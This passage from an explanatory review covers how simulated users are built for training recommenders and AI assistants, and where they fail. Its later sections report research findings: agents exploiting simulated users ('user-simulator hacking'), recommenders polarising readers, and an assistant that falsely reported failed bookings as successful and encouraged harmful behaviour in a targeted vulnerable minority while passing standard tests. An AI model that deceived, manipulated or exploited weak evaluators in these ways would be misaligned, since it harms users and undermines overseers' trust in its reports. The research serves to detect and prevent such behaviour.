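where both probabilities come from the old recommender's data. For a purchase after product A, this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which turns the true 80% into 50%. The factor is 1 only if the reply does not affect the label. Collecting more conversations with the old recommender would not remove the error.

### Errors that multiply over a conversation

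Fixing the label in advance causes another problem when the recommender changes. Suppose a developer wants to simulate only successful conversations. Half of all users make an easy request and half make a difficult one. The old recommender succeeds with every easy request and half of the difficult ones, so two-thirds of its successful conversations start with an easy request. A stricter new recommender succeeds with half of the easy requests and a tenth of the difficult ones, so the proportion rises to five-sixths.

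A simulator trained on the old data will start two-thirds of its successful conversations with an easy request. To correct this share to five-sixths, the developer has to weight these conversations by (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25 and the other successful ones by (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5. The weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.125.

In a longer conversation, the weights for each step multiply. If the variance at every step is at least η, Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the variance of the combined weight after T steps is at least

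(1 + η)ᵀ − 1.

With η = 0.125, this is about 2.2 after 10 steps and 9.5 after 20. A few conversations with very large weights then dominate any corrected average. The growth occurs even if the simulator has learned the old data perfectly, but it requires a mismatch at every step, and a new recommender doesn't necessarily cause one.

### Three remedies, tested on shoe shoppers

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three ways to avoid these problems. A developer can use only labels that describe the user before the conversation starts, such as low patience. The simulator can instead update a written description of the user's mood and current intent at every turn, using only the conversation so far. Or it can receive a description of the recommender it will interact with, such as the recommender's written instructions, and learn how users respond to different kinds of recommender.

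They tested the last two on conversations in which real people shopped for shoes with different AI assistants. They trained the simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four new ones. The first three columns of figures in the table are for one of those four, which was extremely terse. The last column covers all four and gives the variance in how many words simulated users wrote during conversations of six or more turns, relative to real users.

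| Simulator | Words per turn | Negative sentiment | Gradually refining the request | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% | 1.00 |
| Label from the finished conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% | 7.19 |
| Same label, with assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% | 2.14 |
| Intent and mood updated each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% | 1.44 |
| Updated each turn, with assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% | 1.07 |

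With both remedies, the simulator came very close to real users. Real people had talked to the same new assistants, so this is strong evidence that a language-model user can adapt to a new policy. However, the measures describe how people wrote, not which shoes they chose.

The results were less impressive on a general collection of conversations with AI assistants. Real users wrote an average of 4.3 messages. A simulator given a label summarising the whole conversation wrote 7.4, and one that updated the user's state at each turn wrote 4.8. Real users gradually refined their requests in 48% of conversations, compared with 29% for the simulator with the label and 30% for the one with the changing state. Removing hindsight from the labels made the length of conversations more realistic but barely changed how often simulated users refined their requests.

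In another experiment, Tennenholtz and colleagues tried to simulate frustrated shoppers. When they gave simulated users a label specifying that the user ended up frustrated, 75% to 78% became frustrated, whichever assistant they met. When they replaced this label with an impatient personality whose mood depended on the assistant's replies, the share ranged from 10% with an empathetic assistant to 39% with a dry, wordy one. These differences are plausible, but the study had no separate group of impatient real shoppers to check them against.

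A written state that changes during the visit could also record that a shopper no longer needs a phone charger. But a language model wrote the training descriptions from the conversations, so they may misstate what people felt or wanted. The remedies keep information about later events out of a label, though the label may still be wrong.

### Hindsight in a test of sales conversations

Language-model users also tend to be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, looked for the same fault in sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, where records showed who eventually paid. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resistant)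 to 4 (ready to buy).

The simulated messages were too keen by 0.09 points for customers who later paid and by 0.40 for those who did not. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. When Chen instructed the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its messages were not keen enough by 0.19 points for buyers and still too keen by 0.10 for non-buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other because the simulator still could not identify which customers should lose interest.

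This conclusion may be too harsh, because the simulator was given only the conversation so far, while Chen grouped customers by what happened later. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of customers say they are busy and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and pay. A simulator that gives each reply half the time matches real behaviour exactly, yet its replies will seem too keen among the non-buyers and too reluctant among the buyers. The instructed simulator's errors follow this pattern. The original simulator's average error of +0.24 is better evidence of excessive cooperation than the gap between the two groups, because some of that gap reflects intentions that customers had not yet revealed.

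### Using intent only during training

UserArena, the comparison of simulators with a past trial on a shopping platform, trains its simulator using a summary of the whole visit that the simulator is not given. A language model summarises the shopper's preferences, concerns and criteria from each finished session, leaving out specific products, actions and outcomes. A teacher model uses this summary to guide the simulator's training, and a limit keeps the teacher's predictions close to those it would make without the summary. The simulator receives only the page and the history so far. It has to make the same prediction for all shoppers with the same history, so the teacher's information about individual sessions should largely average out.

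Zhao and colleagues compared their simulator with Customer-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning on shopping behaviour. Theirs predicted the next action correctly 32.0% of the time and Customer-R1 31.1%, but theirs predicted 71% of the real change in click rate in the past trial, while Customer-R1 predicted only 19%. As with Didi's drivers, a simulator's accuracy at single steps was a poor guide to how well it reproduced a larger effect. Two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, used without special training, overestimated the change by more than half, so their greater general ability did not make them accurate simulators.

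The summary of intent may not explain the better forecast, because the two specialised simulators differ in several other ways. For example, one takes images of the page as input and the other takes text. Zhao and colleagues found that removing any part of their training method, including the summary, worsened at least one of four measures of behaviour, but that comparison did not include the forecast of the trial's result.

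## How can training on a simulated population harm real users?

An inaccurate simulator can harm people only after a company releases a recommender trained on it. The recommender may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, or the simulated population may have left out the people whom the recommender treats badly. The recommender may also have learned to steer people towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

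### Why the highest score is usually too high

Model exploitation can begin before any reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has 100 policies that would all serve real users equally well. The simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and the developer releases the policy with the highest score. Because the policies are equally good, the highest score goes to the one with the largest positive error, so on average that score overstates how well the released policy will serve real users.

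Only about 1% of such errors exceed 2.33 points, so the largest of 100 is usually somewhere near that. Its exact mean is

∫ z × 100 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹⁹ dz ≈ 2.51,

where φ(z) is the probability density of an error of size z and Φ(z)⁹⁹ is the probability that the other 99 errors are all smaller. The developer should therefore expect the winner to do about 2.5 points worse than its score.

If the policies really are equally good, this disappoints the developer but doesn't harm users. If, however, the existing policy has a true value of 0 and all 100 new ones have a true value of −1, the highest-scoring new one will still get about 1.5 in the simulator, so the developer will replace the existing policy with a worse one.

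Reinforcement learning searches through many more policies than this. There are about a million possible policies for choosing between two options in each of 20 situations, and the largest of a million independent errors averages 4.9 points. That figure is only illustrative, because similar policies have similar errors. Training can also reach policies unlike anything in the logs, where the simulator's errors are larger. If their standard deviation is three points instead of one, the best of just 100 policies will have a score about 7.5 points too high.

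### Penalties and ensembles

A developer can lower the scores of policies that depend on unfamiliar situations, as Shi and colleagues did for unusual actions in Virtual Taobao. A simple version subtracts the simulator's estimated uncertainty from each score. This keeps out some bad policies, but also some good ones. Suppose the simulator correctly scores a new policy at 2, with an uncertainty of 3, and a more familiar policy at 1, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The adjusted scores are −1 and 0.5, so the developer releases the familiar policy and users miss the better one.

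A developer can estimate the uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of simulators fitted to the same logs from different starting points or with different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to differ where the logs contain little evidence. Averaging their scores for each policy also cancels some of the errors. If 15 simulators had independent errors, the winner of the 100 equally good policies would score only about 0.65 points too high, but the developer would have to train and run all 15.

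But simulators that learn from the same logs are unlikely to have independent errors. If half the variance of each error is shared by all 15, the winner's score is still about 1.8 points too high, and the shared part can't be detected from how much the simulators disagree. In the phone-charger example, all 15 might predict the same 0.6 probability that someone who has just bought a charger will click on the next one.

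### Training across many simulators

Chen, He and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble differently in *Sim2Rec*. They trained 15 simulators and treated each as one way that real users might behave. A neural network learns to infer a user's pattern of behaviour from their responses so far. The recommender's policy takes this estimate as an input, so it can adapt to each user instead of using one compromise for everyone.

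Suppose that in one simulator users click on familiar content with probability 0.6 and on new content with probability 0.2, and that in another the probabilities are reversed. Over ten pages, a recommender that always shows familiar content gets an average of 6 clicks from the first kind of user and 2 from the second. A policy that tries each kind of content twice, then correctly chooses the better one for the remaining six pages, averages 1.6 + 3.6 = 5.2 clicks from either kind of user. With the first kind, it gets 0.8 fewer clicks than the recommender that always shows familiar content, because it shows new content on two pages to find out which kind of user it has. The approach also depends on real users resembling at least one of the simulators closely enough for the policy to respond well.

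As further safeguards, Sim2Rec reduces the reward where the simulators disagree and keeps simulated trajectories short so that errors have less time to build up. Short trajectories also contain less evidence about long-term effects, which is a drawback for a system meant to improve long-term engagement. Filters deal with some of the remaining problems. When the researchers removed safeguards to see what each contributed, they found that recommenders exploited the simulators and that some errors were common to the whole set, so diversity among the simulators was not enough.

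In a seven-day live test at Didi, the gain was 6.9% with Sim2Rec and 0.1% without it. This is encouraging evidence that a policy can transfer from imperfect simulators to real people. But a week is too short to establish a long-term benefit, and the result cannot show how much each safeguard contributed.

### Exploiting a language-model user

Simulated users based on language models have their own weaknesses that an assistant can learn to exploit. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a conversation partner even when the partner is wrong. An assistant trained on sycophantic users can earn their approval without completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator too, so that it behaves more like real users before the assistant learns from it.

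A stricter definition of success does not remove the problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training AI agents to handle customers' requests by changing records in a database. An agent succeeds only if the final records match the correct ones, so satisfying the simulated customer is not enough. Even so, agents' rewards kept rising with the simulated user they trained on, but their performance with a different one rose and then fell. The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking" and reports that training with a variety of simulated users helps. The agents had presumably come to rely on one simulator's way of asking for things.

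A recommender can similarly exploit errors in its simulated users. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* relabelled simulated users with low activity as highly active, leaving their tastes unchanged. As recommendations became less relevant on later pages, the low-activity users watched much less, but the relabelled users kept watching many poorly matched items. A recommender trained on the relabelled users could learn that long feeds of irrelevant videos work well, whereas real people with those tastes would probably leave.

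*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes unusually helpful customers as an "easy mode" for the agents that serve them. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of purchase, while a real one might ask for help with a return "under Sarah". An agent that trains mostly on such detailed requests gets little practice at asking for missing information.

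*MIMESIS* (2026) tries to make the training harder in realistic ways. Its simulated user learns from human conversations and from examples of 13 behaviour patterns. Across eight training environments, agents trained with this simulator did better with all nine user models reserved for testing than agents trained with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the user. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulated user. But the nine test users were also models, so the comparison could miss any trait they share with the training simulator.

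### A minority that disappears from the average

A simulator can predict most people accurately and still conceal serious harm to the rest. Suppose a new policy improves the experience of 90% of users by 1 point and worsens it for the other 10% by 5 points. The average effect is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4.

If the simulated population contains nobody from the minority, the simulated average is +1 instead, which is too optimistic. No breakdown of the results can show the harm, because no simulated user experiences it.

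The omission can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose a gentler policy would improve everyone's experience by 0.5 points. Its true average is higher than the harmful policy's, 0.5 against 0.4, but the simulator scores the harmful policy at 1 and the gentler one at 0.5. Including some of the minority may not correct the ranking. If they make up 2% of the simulated population, the harmful policy still scores 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. The simulator ranks the two policies correctly only if the minority's simulated share exceeds one-twelfth, or about 8.3%.

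Building a new simulator from later data may make the problem worse. If half of the harmed users leave the service and everyone else stays, the minority's share falls from 10% to 5.3%. Even in a simulator that reproduces the remaining users perfectly, the harmful policy would score 0.68, again higher than the gentler policy. Developers who model only current users would therefore treat the departure of dissatisfied users as a change in the population's preferences.

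The right proportions would solve the ranking problem in this example, but an average of +0.4 can still include a loss of 5 points for one group, so developers also need results for each group. They can then decide whether a benefit to most people justifies the harm to the others, or train the recommender to improve the result for the worst-off group. Both options require knowing which groups to look for and having enough data to predict how each responds.

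### How much of real behaviour simulators miss

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 24 language-model simulators represented the variety of people who use AI assistants. The study sampled 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulator then held its own conversations, using goals taken from the real ones, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in goals.

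A language model described each user's behaviour, including how the user made requests, supplied background information and reacted to answers. Mehri and colleagues grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how many real and simulated users fell into each. If P(c) is the real share of cluster c and Q(c) the simulated share, one of their measures is

Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)].

This measure becomes large when simulated users rarely show a behaviour that is common among real ones. For example, if a group makes up 10% of real users but only 1% of simulated users, the measure is 0.14. Exchanging P and Q gives a second measure, which is more sensitive to behaviour that simulated users show but real users don't. In the same example, it is 0.07.

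The table shows a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which counts both kinds of mismatch and is zero for identical populations. The first row compares the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, trained to simulate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
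| UserLM-8b, trained to simulate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

For coding, even the closest simulator was almost nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. For most simulators the first two measures were similar, so the simulators missed real behaviour and also produced behaviour that was rare or absent among real people.

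Using a larger model did not reliably help. Combining two simulators with different weaknesses produced a population closer to real users than either did alone, which supports training with varied simulators. The study shows that a simulated population can be unrealistic even when each user in it is convincing. However, it did not test recommendation, and people who talk to an assistant in unusual ways are not necessarily vulnerable.

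*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users gave misleading estimates of how well AI agents served real people and obscured differences between demographic groups. The simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than real users. A system tuned to them could work badly for people who communicate differently, even if its average score was high.

Adding demographic labels may not fix this. *SAGE* (2025) warns that user characteristics generated by a language model may over-represent majority groups. It also cites research finding that language models imitate majority behaviour more faithfully and can produce stereotypes when told to play a member of a minority. A simulation could therefore include the right number of people from each group and still get the responses of some of them wrong.

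### Changing users to earn more clicks

The harms described so far come from predicting people wrongly. A recommender can also cause harm when it correctly predicts how its recommendations will change people. If it is trained to maximize clicks over a long period, changing a user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy may get it more clicks than serving the current ones.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) demonstrated this with simulated readers of political posts. The recommender showed each reader 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side gradually made readers more likely to click on their own side's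 posts, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Showing this reader 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks if nothing changed. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the probability of a left-wing click to 0.75. The recommender then earns

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

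The eight unpopular posts cost a few clicks early on, but the reader's stronger partisanship more than repays them.

The trained recommender followed this pattern. It used mostly centrist and left-wing posts to identify left-wing readers, then showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter of the visit and left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It had no way to polarise the centrist reader and largely followed that reader's initial preferences. It used the same strategies with simulated readers who had not been part of the training.

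Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then used whichever had earned the most clicks. It collected a similar number of clicks, so deliberately polarising readers brought little extra reward, yet repeated training kept producing recommenders that did so. The simpler recommender would also have done some harm, because some of its random posts would have polarised readers.

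The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover and use the polarising effect of posts without being instructed to. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that effect into the simulator, so the experiment cannot show how strongly real posts polarise people.

### A causal test for user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour user tampering. A policy exploits user tampering if it makes a different recommendation, in at least one situation, from a policy trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' later preferences. A developer can make this comparison in a simulator by turning the effect off and training again, but no company can make it on a live service, because it cannot stop recommendations from influencing people.

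The definition also explains why some existing safeguards do not help. Researchers had proposed several against reward tampering, in which a program interferes with how its own reward is calculated. A recommender that polarises readers changes the people who click but not the calculation, since a click still earns 1 point. Several of the safeguards also require that the hidden variable the program might tamper with does not affect what the program observes next. For a recommender, that variable is the user's interests, which it learns about because they affect clicks.

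Another possible safeguard is to fit a model of the user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the user later does. The recommender then gains nothing from changing the user's preferences. But someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons will keep getting recommendations based on her old interests. A better safeguard has to distinguish changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

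### Forecasting preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed making that comparison before releasing a recommender. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. The value the user gets from the item is the product uₜᵀxₜ, which is high when the two lists match.

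Logs record choices but not preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to read the pages and choices so far and assign a probability to each possible set of preferences the user might have next. An assumed choice rule turns these into predicted choices:

P(choice | page, history) = Σ P(choice | u, page) × P(u | history),

where the sum runs over the possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network to make the logged choices probable. In doing so, the network learns how preferences tend to change after different recommendations, although nobody has observed the preferences themselves.

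To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a developer shows the simulated user one of its pages, samples a choice, adds the page and the choice to the history, and repeats. The simulator needs varied logs, as other learned simulators do. Carroll and colleagues expect a real company to have them because it will have used many different policies.

Checking the method required known preferences, so the test used a second set of simulated users in place of real people. These users' preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see, while giving some weight to their current ones. The network learned from 7,500 sequences of ten choices, which users made under a mixture of recommenders.

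A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. A recommender that considered only the next choice had a weaker effect in the same direction. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. Carroll and colleagues call the shifts under random recommendations "natural" and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender.

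### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues then valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have had after natural shifts. The table shows the totals for recommenders trained directly on the stand-ins for real users.

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Short-sighted | Long-term reward | Long-term reward with penalty |
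|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term reward produced the most engagement and changed users' preferences the most, so a company that measured only engagement would have picked it. But the items it chose had almost no value by the users' original preferences, and negative value by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

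The penalised recommender was trained on the sum of all three values, weighted equally. It could still change users, but it lost reward when they chose items they would otherwise have valued little. Users' preferences stayed much closer to both their original and natural ones. Engagement fell by 30% compared with unpenalised training, a larger drop than the "slight" one Carroll and colleagues describe. The improvement in the other two rows is partly expected, because training rewarded those quantities directly. The experiment shows that training can limit preference shifts, but not whether a real person would be happier with the result.

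A company would have to train on the learned user model instead. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still worked even though the model was imperfect. On the stand-ins for real users, the recommender scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the same three measures with the penalty, and 6.40, −1.24 and −1.83 without it.

Forecasts of the harm were less accurate. For the unpenalised recommender, the learned user model estimated the value under natural preferences at +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. The estimate was similarly wrong for the unpenalised recommender that had never trained on this model, so exploitation of the model was probably not the main cause. In this experiment, the model still correctly ranked the penalised recommender as safer than the unpenalised one.

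### What counts as a shift

These estimates depend on the assumed choice rule, because a stronger preference and more careful choosing can produce the same clicks. Suppose a user's probability of clicking on one kind of story rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the softmax rule, with a reward of 0 for not clicking, either the user's preference has shifted, raising the story's reward from 0.41 to 1.39, or the preference is unchanged and the user now chooses 3.4 times as carefully.

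In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users chose more carefully with some preferences than with others, and the method had the correct rule for this difference. When the researchers tried an incorrect rule, estimates of preferences stayed close to those of an ideal method given the users' true dynamics, but the rule predicted choices less well, which would give a developer some warning. Comparing predictions cannot, however, distinguish between rules that predict choices equally well. If users choose on impulse, an incorrect rule might lead a developer to protect a temptation as though it were a lasting preference.

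Using random recommendations as the point of comparison is also a judgement, because their effects on people are hardly neutral. If most of a catalogue is gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip. Departures from the natural path aren't always bad either. A listener may be glad that a recommender introduced her to jazz, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes. Their ideal comparison would be with a person who could consider all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed, but no dataset contains such a person.

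*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the comparison by proposing an influence budget, which limits how far a system may move a person's preferences in a single step, relative to a reference policy, and in total over a period. Carroll and colleagues' penalty still allows a large shift if the gain in engagement is large enough, whereas a strict budget would not. Someone has to choose the reference policy and the size of the budget, and the paper notes that the appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

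### Finding the people who can be manipulated

A language-model assistant can influence users in more ways than a recommender that only chooses which posts to show. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to earn approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make replies the users had liked more likely and those they had disliked less likely.

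In one task, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Simulated users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when users wanted encouragement. These habits emerged within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already been through safety training.

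Williams and colleagues then made only a small minority of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, while the others gave better feedback for sound advice. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Any consistent difference in the descriptions would be enough for it to identify these users, even if the descriptions did not call them gullible.

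Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, a random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of missing all of them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users looked the same as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on behaviour in the therapy task, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to recognise. Like the simulator in Turing-RL that learned to please a fixed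 judge, the assistant exploited a weakness in the system that scored it.

The assistant gave only one or two replies in each conversation, so manipulation did not depend on long-term planning. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to change this, but they did not show it.

### Why realism helps both sides

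A recommender cannot learn to manipulate tastes by training on simulated users whose tastes never change. It may still shift real people's preferences by accident, and the simulation will not show this. If the simulated users' preferences change realistically, the developer can see the effect, but the recommender can also learn to exploit those changes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a single rule for how preferences change both polarised the simulated readers and let the researchers observe the polarisation.

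A simulated population without vulnerable users would hide the harm a policy does to them. But when Williams and colleagues included such users in training, the assistant learned to single them out. Leaving them out of training would keep the assistant from learning this particular behaviour, but the developer would still need to include them in testing.

Unlike the recommender, the developer has access to the simulated user's hidden state, and so can check whether a rise in clicks came with a change in preferences. The developer could train the recommender on users with fixed preferences, then test it on users whose preferences can change. The recommender would have less opportunity to learn manipulation, but it would also be unable to plan for legitimate changes, such as a beginner's growing interest in classical music. The test would still be necessary, because even Carroll and colleagues'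 short-sighted recommender changed users' preferences.

The researchers chose settings that rewarded manipulation, which is a good reason not to read these experiments as forecasts of what real platforms will do. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful preference influence occurs in practice. Williams and colleagues ran no trial with real users, partly because it could have been unethical. They do cite a study by Wen and others in which a language model given similar training misled people evaluating its answers in lower-stakes tasks. They argue that their result needs only a small fraction of real users to give feedback that rewards harmful behaviour, which is plausible for a service with millions of users.

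Training a recommender on live users creates the same incentive to change them, and any manipulation it learns during training affects real people. With a simulator, a developer can find some of these effects before release and discard the policy. After a small release, the developer can compare predicted clicks with real ones. The developer can't check predicted preferences this way, so they would also have to ask users whether they welcome the change.
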